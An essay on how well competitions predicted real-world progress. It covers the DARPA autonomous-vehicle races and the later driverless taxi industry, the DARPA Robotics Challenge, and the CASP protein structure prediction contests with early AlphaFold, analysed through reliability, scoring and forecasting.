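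Her starting point matters nearly as much. The four best vehicles of 2004 drove 25.3 miles between them, or 6.3 miles per failure. If she starts there and keeps the slower doubling time, the chance that at least one of those four finishes in October 2005 is 29%, not 2%. That is probably too high, since she would be picking the four after seeing how they did, but the 2005 results show that starting from the whole field's average gives too low a chance. An honest forecast in March 2004 would have had to cover a very wide range. To narrow it, she needed later measurements of miles per failure, which the teams had in their test logs.

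### When the model misleads

The formula doesn't hold if one obstacle stops every entrant, because it assumes that better general reliability eventually gets a vehicle through everything on the course. In the version with steps, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step, so a zero at any step makes the whole product zero. Miles per failure could then rise for years on the rest of the course while the chance of finishing stayed at zero.

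The 2004 results looked a little like this. Nine vehicles stopped within 1.3 miles, none stopped in the next 3.9, and the last four stopped between miles 5.2 and 7.4, soon after the road became narrow and steep. Nagle, who was building a vehicle for a rival team, noted that none had made it past the first hill. All the vehicles with lasers used scanners that read a single line at a time, and he concluded that these "aren't going to solve this problem" and that the teams needed a true 3D scanner. Stanley won the next race with five single-line scanners on its roof. Nagle was an engineer who knew the technology and had studied the failures closely, so it is evidently hard to tell after one race whether an obstacle is impassable or just difficult.

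Failures can also be linked, either across vehicles or within one. The 91% chance that at least one of 23 vehicles finishes at 57 miles per failure holds only if they fail independently. If they all relied on the same GPS signal and one outage would stop them all, the chance could fall as low as 10%, the figure for a single vehicle. A Carnegie Mellon adviser told Route Fifty that Sandstorm's run in 2004 ended in a series of minor failures that built on one another, beginning with the loss of its front sensors. A vehicle damaged in this way is more likely to fail in its next mile than it was in its first.

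Better recovery raises *m* even if errors stay just as common, because only errors that end the run count towards it. Before it got stuck, Sandstorm hit three fence posts and a boulder and carried on each time, once by reversing and finding its way back to the trail. Suppose a vehicle makes a serious error every 10 miles and recovers from 90% of them. It then averages 100 miles per failure and has a 27% chance of finishing the 2005 course. If it learns to recover from 95%, the average doubles to 200 miles and the chance rises to 52%, but an observer who counted only errors would see no change.

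The same questions have come up for AI systems that carry out long tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applied the constant-rate model to these systems. The philosopher Toby Ord had supported that model, but he withdrew his support in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a new analysis found that the systems' failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

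## From the 2007 city race to driverless taxis

In April 2006, six months after the second desert race, DARPA announced a third contest, the Urban Challenge. Vehicles would have to drive about 60 miles through a mock town among other moving cars and obey California's traffic rules. The race took place in November 2007 on a former air force base in Victorville, California, and six of the 11 finalists completed the course. A forecaster who used the desert races as a reference class had reason to expect failure, because no vehicle had got past eight miles in the first one.

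Carnegie Mellon University won with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe it built with General Motors and other companies. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that 89 teams registered and that DARPA cut the field in stages to 53, 36 and then 11. On race day the robots shared the streets with about 50 human-driven cars. Boss finished the 53-mile final course in 4 hours and 10 minutes, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's car, Junior. Two robots collided once, at very low speed and without damage. Six robots finished, but only three did so without human help, so a pass/fail threshold that required finishing unaided would have halved the number of successes.

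### What Boss added to the desert methods

Stanley only had to sense the ground ahead and follow a list of points through the desert, while Boss had to detect traffic on all sides and choose its own route. Boss's software tracked other vehicles with lasers and radar, and represented each one as a rectangle with a predicted path. Two sensor pods above the front doors could swivel to scan side roads.

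Three layers of software planned the driving. The first compared routes to the next checkpoint by travel time, including the delay from any U-turn. The second handled traffic rules, such as when to change lanes and who had priority at a junction. The third chose among short paths, much as Stanley's software had.

Urmson and colleagues call Boss's ability to recover from errors a key element of its win. If Boss could find no safe path along its lane, it tried to reach a point 20 metres ahead, then 30, then 40. If that failed, it backed up 10 metres to view the obstacle from a different angle and tried again. After that, it made a U-turn if there was a lane going the other way. If it hadn't moved a metre in five minutes, the software sent it to a random point nearby. During the race, Boss got stuck at a stop line because a bug had left the car ahead on its map after that car drove off. The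 recovery software eventually turned Boss round and took another route, which added 2.7 kilometres.

The team increased its testing from less than 16 kilometres of full system tests in February 2007 to more than 1,500 in the first three weeks of October. During one endurance test, a 2-millimetre cut in a wire shut off all the car's electrical power, a fault that might otherwise have first appeared in the race.

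### The left turn

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They contrasted tasks that follow well-understood rules, such as arithmetic, with tasks that depend on recognising patterns. Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes their description of a driver turning left against traffic, who "confronts a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, storefronts and a traffic policeman, and must estimate the size and position of each.

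DARPA tested this manoeuvre in the qualifying round. One of the three courses required vehicles to merge into dense moving traffic and turn across it, and Urmson and colleagues say this was the hardest part for many vehicles. Boss passed without most of the pattern recognition Levy and Murnane had in mind. Its engineers preferred direct measurements of distance and speed to camera images, which hold more information but are harder to interpret. The software counted an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or car park. Boss would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. The mock town also had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

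So robots could make the turn within three years of the prediction, but only in a simplified town. On public roads the argument held up for much longer. In 2016, the transport engineer Steven Shladover's *The truth about self driving cars* still put left turns across traffic first in its list of unsolved problems. Software that learns from large amounts of data eventually undermined the argument. As the sociologist Karen Levy (2021) points out, it now matters less whether anybody can define a task clearly.

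### Forecasts after the wins

After the 2007 race, Whittaker, who led the winning team, said that once people's view of what is possible changes, "it never goes back", according to Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge*. Engineers were more guarded in their technical papers. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun (2010) thought the main elements of autonomous driving were in place. But he called both contests "far simpler than everyday driving" and the cars "far too unreliable for practical use", and said their components had to become orders of magnitude more reliable. He expected cars to take over the driving on highways first and driverless taxis to come later, but gave no dates.

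Others did give dates, including people with access to the best test data.

| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012: Google co-founder Sergey Brin says ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents could ride, with an employee at the wheel; tests with an empty driver's seat began that autumn |
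| March 2015: Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, says his team is committed to making sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | Late 2019 | A small group of test riders near Phoenix could get a car without a driver |
| October 2017: Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, says it will deploy a fleet in lower Manhattan | Early 2018 | Cruise shelved the plan |
| April 2019: Elon Musk says Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None; Tesla began a small pilot in Austin in June 2025 |

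The Cruise forecast comes from a Dow Jones report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Sloppy Journalism about “Fully Autonomous” (Except Not) Robot Cars* (2017), and the date of Tesla's pilot comes from Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*. Brin's forecast was the closest. Urmson, as lead author of the paper on Boss, had warned that its test methods would probably not be enough for cars sold to the public, but he still set a target that was too early.

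This list probably over-represents bold forecasts that failed, because people remember them. Some people were more cautious at the time. Wladawsky-Berger (2016) described a meeting where some expected fully autonomous cars to be everywhere "within a decade or so", while he and others doubted it. Ten years later, driverless taxis are common in parts of some cities but absent from most places, so the doubters were closer to being right.

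### From Google's project to paid rides

Thrun started Google's self-driving project in 2009, and in 2016 it became a separate company, Waymo. Many of the people came from the contests. Dmitri Dolgov, now one of Waymo's two chief executives, co-wrote *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), the paper on Junior.

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. In October 2020, almost 13 years after the city race, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area.

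Two of Waymo's rivals dropped out after serious crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was not watching. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

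Waymo says it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Waymo, 2026). By late October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) put its total at more than 300 million autonomous miles. The most detailed official data come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

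Waymo still has trouble forecasting its own growth. In February 2026, when it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana set out a path to a million a week within the year, Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in March. On 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, which tracks the figure.

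### The reliability that public roads require

The contests needed cars that could drive tens of miles without failing, and Stanley's best distance before its race was 418 miles. Cars on public roads must go much farther between failures. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, July 2026) reported on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US body. In the study, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million autonomous miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The table converts these and other figures into the average distance between events.

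| Event | Miles per event |
|---|---|
| Boss might have asked for human help, 2007 race | 18 |
| Remote staff help a Waymo car, California, July to September 2026 | 204 |
| Waymo car has any contact, however minor, same place and months | 166,000 |
| Human driver crashes, Insurance Institute study | 246,000 |
| Waymo car crashes, same study | 781,000 |
| Waymo car is in a crash with an injury, Waymo's data to September 2026 | 1.5 million |

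The last figure comes from two statements by the company. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together they imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. The independent study found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smaller but still large.

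Anyone extrapolating from the desert races would have expected all this much sooner. Going from 418 miles to 246,000 takes a little over nine doublings, so at the races' rate of about one doubling every four months, cars would have matched human drivers by late 2008. The calculation is crude, because a test failure in the desert differs from a crash and city streets are harder than an empty trail. Those differences are also reasons the desert trend could not continue onto public roads.

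Driverless cars still need help fairly often. Boss's team identified three moments in the race when the car might have asked for assistance, or one every 18 miles. Waymo's rate is only about 11 times better, though on much harder roads. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which works out to almost one remote-help stop per car per day. This is tolerable because a taxi can usually stop safely and wait. Urmson and colleagues recommended remote help in 2008 as a way to simplify the software.

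Much of the remaining work involves handling rare situations. Thrun's examples were new roads, moved lanes and construction zones, none of which the DARPA contests had tested. If a dangerous situation came up once every 100,000 miles, Boss would have had about a 2% chance of encountering it in the roughly 1,900 miles it drove during development. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 and would have encountered it about 330 times.

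Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. Thrun put US road deaths at 42,000 a year, and Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so there is one death for roughly every 71 million miles. Under the constant-rate model, a fleet would have to drive three times that distance, about 214 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Buntz put Waymo's total at 96 million miles in June 2025, and it passed 214 million some time in the following 15 months.

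Liability makes companies even more cautious. When a person crashes, that driver usually gets the blame, and other people keep driving. A company is responsible for every car that runs its software, and a regulator can stop the whole fleet after one crash, as happened to Cruise.

Cost was another obstacle. According to Buntz, the spinning laser scanner that became the industry standard cost $75,000 in 2007, while scanners now cost a few hundred dollars. Waymo's taxi service still appears to lose a lot of money. Hong reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard.

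### What the contest could tell a forecaster

The 2007 race was arguably a poor guide to driverless cars on public roads. It left out pedestrians, traffic lights, bad weather and dense traffic, and Boss recognised objects only crudely. Modern systems recognise them with neural networks trained on enormous amounts of driving data. Nobody at Victorville had shown that this approach would work, so the race did not prove that the whole problem was solvable.

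The 2007 race was still good evidence about a large part of the problem. Later systems kept Thrun's three main elements (perception, planning and control), and driving on a map prepared in advance, which several teams tried in 2007, became normal practice. Forecasts without a date have also done well. American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* predicted that if millions of driverless cars ever used public roads, they would be far safer than cars with human drivers. There are only thousands so far, but their crash data suggest the prediction is right.

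The second reading therefore fits better. The contest was a good guide to whether driverless taxis were feasible but a bad guide to when they would arrive. A forecaster in 2007 could have looked up how often human drivers crash and seen that robots needed to become thousands of times more reliable than a 53-mile course required. But the race gave no evidence of how fast reliability would improve on public streets, so an honest forecast for driverless taxis would have needed to span decades.

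## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012 to 2015

After the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, radiation kept workers from reaching valves that needed to be turned. In April 2012 DARPA announced a contest for robots that could do such work. They would have to drive a utility vehicle, cross rubble, open doors, climb a ladder, cut through a wall and close valves while their operators stayed at a safe distance. The operators could control the robots over a radio link, whereas the vehicles in the earlier contests had to drive themselves. This makes the results much harder to interpret.

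DARPA started with a simulated contest in June 2013, which 26 teams from eight countries entered, according to the U.S. Army's *Eight teams earn DARPA funds for 2014 robotics finals*. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), in Florida, came first with 52 points, 13 ahead of the next team. DARPA gave the six best teams funding and an Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics (DARPA, 2013). The simulation predicted IHMC's later results well, since the team took first or second place in all three phases of the challenge, according to *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017). The simulation gave no information about SCHAFT, a Tokyo company that built its own robot and did not enter the simulated contest.

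### The trials of December 2013

Sixteen teams competed at a speedway in Homestead, Florida, on 20 and 21 December 2013. They attempted eight tasks separately, had half an hour for each, and could reset their robots between tasks, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Cables powered the robots, and safety lines could catch them if they fell. Each task was worth up to four points.

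SCHAFT won with 27 of the 32 points and full marks in six tasks. IHMC had 20 points, Carnegie Mellon's team Tartan Rescue 18 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 16. The scores of all 16 teams, listed in *DARPA Trials 2013* (Hetherington, 2013), average 9.75 points, or 30% of the maximum. Three teams scored nothing, including one from NASA's Johnson Space Center that had built its robot more or less from scratch and had little time to practise.

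Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, said at the start that he would be thrilled if even one team scored half the points. Four did, and at the closing ceremony he said the event had exceeded his expectations "multiple, multiple times over" (DARPA, 2013). He was more measured in Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, saying teams had done "somewhat better" than expected.

The robots were still slow and needed a lot of help. In *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, Ackerman describes teams using tape measures to place their robots at the start of a task, and spectators cheering when a robot took one step after standing still for five or ten minutes.

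### The finals of June 2015

Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. The robots now had one hour to complete a course of eight tasks. They ran on batteries and had no safety lines. While a robot was inside the mock building, its operators had a constant link of only 9,600 bits per second, about as fast as a modem from around 1990. A faster link for images opened at intervals. Each team had one run a day, and its better run counted.

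Three teams completed all eight tasks. Team KAIST, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, won the $2 million first prize by finishing in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC took 50:26 and Tartan Rescue 55:15. Another four teams completed seven tasks, and four completed none. Popular Science's *Robots Are Terrible At Driving Cars* reported that some robots set out on foot because their teams had given up on the driving task.

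A reset after a fall added ten minutes, according to The Robot Report, so one more reset would have pushed both runners-up, IHMC and Tartan Rescue, past the one-hour limit. Only Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, completed the course on the first day. KAIST and IHMC completed it on the second, as Scientific American reported.

Many robots fell, some several times. The fullest analysis of the failures is *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who used the teams' own reports and video. They found that most of the humanoids fell and that no two-legged robot got back up. A compilation of the falls by the magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million views within a month and probably did more to shape public opinion than the three perfect scores.

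### How much better were the robots?

Every team that scored at the trials returned for the finals except SCHAFT, which Google had bought. Some of the returning teams had changed their members or name. The table compares the share of available points that each team won.

| Team | Trials, 2013 | Finals, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 63% | 100% |
| Tartan Rescue | 56% | 100% |
| MIT | 50% | 88% |
| RoboSimian (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory) | 44% | 88% |
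| WPI-CMU (WRECS in 2013) | 34% | 88% |
| TRACLabs | 34% | 63% |
| TROOPER | 28% | 25% |
| KAIST | 25% | 100% |
| THOR | 25% | 38% |
| ViGIR | 25% | 38% |
| DRC-Hubo | 9% | 75% |
| HKU | 9% | 0% |
| Average | 34% | 67% |

The returning teams doubled their average share in 18 months. The other 11 finalists, most of them new, averaged 33%, hardly more than the 30% the whole field averaged at the trials. A forecaster with the trial scores could have picked out most of the strong teams. The big exception was KAIST, which built a new robot for the finals using what it had learned at the trials. The four best returning teams all completed at least seven tasks.

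Rule changes prevent a clean comparison between the trials and the finals. Several made the finals harder. DARPA cut the total time from four hours to one, removed the safety lines, and added a surprise task each day that teams had been unable to rehearse fully. Other changes made the finals easier. A staircase replaced the ladder, DARPA dropped the fire hose task, and teams could choose between crossing rough terrain and getting through debris. Driving the vehicle and climbing out of it, a single task at the trials, became two. Pratt had said after the trials that he could make the finals a little harder than planned, but Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) write in *NimbRo Rescue* that DARPA reduced the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before the event.

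The scoring also changed, from awarding points for part of a task at the trials to requiring completion at the finals. IHMC earned full marks on four tasks at the trials and completed eight at the finals, while MIT went from two to seven and KAIST from one to eight. Full marks may have been a stricter standard than completion, but these increases show that the improvement was real, and the average in the table may well understate it.

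Speed is harder to compare because the trial scores record points, not minutes. KAIST averaged 5.6 minutes per task at the finals, including travel between tasks, while the trials allowed up to 30 minutes per task. Schwarz and colleagues, whose team NimbRo Rescue came fourth, estimated from video that KAIST turned the valve in 42 seconds, took more than ten minutes to cut the wall, and spent almost a third of its run moving between tasks.

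### Why some teams did well and others failed

Practice explains much of how the teams performed. SCHAFT had 20 months with its robot before the trials, while MIT had four with Atlas. US export rules classed Atlas as a munition, which MIT does not allow on campus, and the paperwork took until August. Before the finals, the RoboSimian team stored behaviours that its robot could repeat during the event, and *Team RoboSimian* (2016) credits this for the robot's consistency.

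Even well-practised behaviours were fragile. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had trained with. A Japanese robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimetres. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that they had not found in months of testing on copies of the course. WPI-CMU's Atlas broke down at least every few days and rarely had both forearms working at once. None of the robots held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall for balance.

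Wheels and tracks helped, but they did not always save time or prevent falls. Four of the five best robots combined legs with wheels or tracks, while IHMC's Atlas relied on two legs alone. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees and ankles. This made it stable on flat floors, but changing posture took so long that it spent more time between tasks than IHMC's walking robot did (856 seconds against 793). CHIMP toppled over despite its tracks, and KAIST's and NimbRo's robots nearly fell.

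The operators mattered at least as much as the robots. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but trying to finish quickly caused operators to make mistakes. They had expected the robots to be the main problem but concluded that the operators were, even though the operators also produced much of the good performance. In a later version, *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals* (Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues, 2018), they name reducing operator errors as the most cost-effective improvement.

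WPI-CMU had designed its software to catch such errors. The software estimated where the robot's weight was heading from its position, its speed and any outside force, such as a wall pushing back against a drill. If that point moved too near the edge of the area under the feet, the robot froze, which usually gave the operator time to move it back to safety. *No Falls, No Resets*, the team's own paper by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that WPI-CMU scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days and was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. Its caution slowed it down, and it finished its first run with only about 30 seconds left.

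CHIMP's team relied instead on recovering from problems. On the first day, the robot got caught on the vehicle as it climbed out and spent nearly 14 minutes on that task, compared with about four for KAIST's robot. The team still completed all eight tasks. Tony Stentz, its leader, said the operators had met problems they had never seen before and had used their long practice to solve them (Pellerin, 2015, in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*).

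### What the humans did

NimbRo divided the valve task between operators and software. One operator drove the robot up to the valve. Another marked the valve's position and angle in a 3D image from the robot's laser scanner. The software then ran a stored sequence in which it opened the hand, moved it in front of the valve, closed the fingers, turned the wrist by up to 286 degrees, let go and started again. Between steps, the operator checked a camera in the hand and corrected the position if necessary. For other tasks, an operator wore a headset and moved the robot's arms directly with hand-held controllers.

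Atkeson and colleagues conclude that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. Software kept the robots balanced and planned their steps, while on most teams people located the objects. Nobody could tell a robot to turn valve 204 and leave it to do the rest. The software usually had one plan per task, written for a type of door or valve the team knew in advance.

A contest score therefore measures a robot and its operators together. KAIST's rise from 25% to 100% could have come from better hardware, better software, a better display or calmer operators, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. This is a serious confound for anyone forecasting what robots will do alone, and it was absent from the 2005 desert race, where the vehicles drove themselves.

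Organisers could separate the robot's contribution from the operator's by running the same mission with and without an operator. Researchers later did this for 16 search missions based on another DARPA contest, set in tunnels and caves. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), one operator describes a robot getting into trouble on its own where a person would have stepped in, but attributes another difference between runs to luck. DARPA did not make that comparison in 2015, so nobody knows how many tasks KAIST's robot would have completed unaided. It may have completed almost none, given how much the teams relied on people to find things.

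### What people expected

Before the finals, public predictions were optimistic but vague. Ackerman expected "a huge improvement in software" within a year and many more competitive teams. Seth Teller, one of the MIT team's leaders, thought in 2014 that his team had nearly caught up with SCHAFT. Both were roughly right about the direction, but neither gave odds that any team would complete the course.

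A forecaster could have used the trial scores to estimate the chance of a perfect run at the finals. If a team's chance of success is the same on each of eight tasks, it needs a 92% chance per task to have an even chance of completing them all. SCHAFT's six full marks out of eight would imply a 10% chance of a perfect run, and IHMC's four out of eight would imply 0.4%. With SCHAFT out of the competition, a forecaster who expected no further progress would have thought a perfect score very unlikely. A forecaster who expected the leading teams to keep improving would still have had to guess how fast, and DARPA could change the tasks at any time before the event. At the finals, the seven best teams completed 93% of the tasks in their better runs.

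Predictions about what would follow were bolder. Gill Pratt expected the contest to allow commercial use of advances that had been 10 to 15 years away, according to Silicon Valley Robotics' *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's team, said this would be "the century of the humanoid robot" and that the contest might bring the humanoid robot's decade forward by ten years. Nobody can check that claim, because we can't know when that decade would have come without the contest.

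### Was it a turnaround?

The leading teams made a partial turnaround. No team earned full marks in every task at the trials, and three completed the whole course at the finals. But the trials didn't require teams to do eight tasks in an hour, so no team had failed that test before. The field as a whole started well above zero and improved steadily, and even in 2015 the typical team completed only half the course.

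*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the official account, describes the contest's purpose as developing and demonstrating technology for disaster response. By that standard there was no turnaround. Atkeson and colleagues judged that none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima, and that among the teams attempting every task, only CHIMP and their own robot would have been useful or might even have survived both days without human rescue. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, published within a month of the finals, was harsher and called for another contest. Atkeson and colleagues also expected a rerun, which DARPA never held, to bring dramatic improvement, and pointed out that driverless cars had had three DARPA contests and humanoids only one.

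Progress afterwards was slow. Driverless taxis took 13 years to go from the city race to a service open to the public, and disaster robots were further from practical use when their contest ended. In 2015, IHMC's robot needed more than two minutes to get through the door, with people helping. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), written by a member of the same laboratory, reports that the lab's newest humanoid goes through doors on its own in tens of seconds.

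## Protein structure prediction contests, 1994 to 2026

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has taken place every two years since 1994. It has used the same main accuracy score since 1998, and its organisers publish all the entries. This gave forecasters a far longer record than DARPA's contests for cars and for robots, which had only two or three rounds each. Even so, CASP's most famous result, in November 2020, surprised almost everyone in the field.

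### The problem, the contest and the score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take years and sometimes fails. Because the sequence determines the shape, researchers have tried for about half a century to calculate the shape from the sequence.

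In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress. Some of them may have been "predicting" shapes they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues started the CASP contest to rule this out. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes are still unpublished, and give the contestants only the sequences. Teams normally have three weeks to send in their models and automatic servers have 72 hours, according to the organisers' account of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, without knowing which team sent which model.

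CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the model over the experimental structure as closely as possible and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. It then works out the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

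If 30% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70.

| GDT_TS | What the model gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Very little; a random model scores this much |
| About 50 | The overall shape, or fold |
| About 70 | The fold and most of the local arrangement |
| Above 90 | The details too, including the side chains, small groups of atoms that branch off the main chain |

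A score of 100 is unrealistic because the experimental structures also contain errors. The organisers consider scores above about 90 competitive with experiment, while Lupas and colleagues set that threshold at 95. CASP ranks its entries but has no pass mark, so people later had to decide what would count as solving the problem.

### The plateau

If a target resembles a protein of known shape, a team can copy that shape and adjust it. Targets with no such relative are much harder. Predictions for these were essentially random in 1994 and slightly better in 1996, when one of the assessors joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Over the next three contests, better search software found more distant relatives, which helped with targets of medium difficulty. Other teams used physics to look for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, but this worked only on some small proteins.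 According to Lupas and colleagues, overall progress largely stopped from 2002 until 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anybody would ever solve the problem.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds prediction systems and competed in 2018, plotted the winning scores on the hard targets. His *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) describes the curve as basically flat for roughly ten years before 2012. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted no progress, which would have been nearly right for the 2014 contest and badly wrong for the next three.

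### How mutations reveal which parts touch

Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences, and the differences hold clues to the shape. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* gives the example of a negatively charged amino acid that touches a positively charged one in the folded protein, although the two are far apart along the chain. Their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes the negative one positive, they repel each other and the protein may not fold. A second mutation that makes the other one negative restores the attraction. The two positions therefore tend to change together as the protein evolves.

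Researchers can find pairs of positions that change together by lining up the sequences of many related proteins. Each pair is a likely contact, so a program can search for a shape that brings the two positions in every pair close together.

CASP began testing predictions of contacts in 1996. After some early progress, the accuracy of the most confident predictions stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, even though sequence databases grew enormously. More data didn't help because the methods of the time examined one pair of positions at a time. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching, and these methods couldn't distinguish such pairs from real contacts. From around 2010, researchers used statistical models that fitted all the pairs at once. Such a model can account for the link between A and C through B, and so discard it.

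The new models needed many related sequences, but most hard targets in 2014 had few known ones, so scores rose only a little that year. In 2016 the best groups' accuracy in predicting contacts jumped to just under 50%.

Around the same time, Jinbo Xu's group applied deep neural networks to the problem. The links between all pairs of positions form a square grid, which a network can process much like an image. Real contacts tend to form patterns in this grid, such as the line produced by two stretches of chain lying side by side. A network trained on many known proteins can use the surrounding pattern to strengthen a faint signal or reject a false one. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, calls Xu's 2016 paper the first real impact of deep learning on the field. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit better statistics for the 2016 improvement and date deep learning's effect on CASP to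 2018.

The table follows the predicted contacts and the shapes themselves.

| CASP round | Accuracy of predicted contacts | Best models on the hardest targets (GDT_TS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2014 | About 20% | Little change after 2002 |
| 2016 | Just under 50% | About 40 |
| 2018 | About 70% | Over 60 |
| 2020 | No further improvement | About 85 |

The contact accuracy figures published by the organisers jumped two years before the large rise in the scores for shapes in 2018. But they would have misled anyone who relied on them afterwards, because contact accuracy stopped rising in 2020 while the scores for shapes went up by more than 20 points.

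The news media paid little attention to the earlier progress. AlQuraishi estimates that scores on the hard targets rose about as much between 2014 and 2016 as in 2018, when DeepMind entered, but the earlier gain generated "few if any headlines". Someone who followed the field only through the news would have seen no progress for 24 years and then two breakthroughs in a row.

### AlphaFold, 2018

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018 with a team of about ten people, mainly machine learning specialists. Their system, AlphaFold, also started from related sequences, but it predicted the distance between two positions instead of only whether they touched. For each pair, the network gave a probability for each range of distances, such as a 60% chance that the positions were 8 to 10 ångströms apart and a 20% chance that they were 10 to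 12.

The program turned these probabilities into a penalty that it could calculate for any proposed shape. In simplified form:

penalty = −Σ log( *p*(*d*) / *r*(*d*) )

The sum runs over all pairs of positions. For each pair, *d* is its distance in the proposed shape, *p*(*d*) is the probability the network gave that distance, and *r*(*d*) is how common the distance is for such a pair in proteins generally. A pair lowers the penalty if *p*(*d*) is greater than *r*(*d*) and raises it if *p*(*d*) is smaller. The program changed the shape in small steps that each reduced the penalty, until it could find no further improvement. The final version also included a term from physics.

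DeepMind's team first tried more complicated ways of building the shape, but found halfway through the contest that this simple one worked just as well. Xu had independently published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out, and some competitors expected him to win. His program kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold used all the probabilities, so that a confident prediction affected the shape more than an uncertain one.

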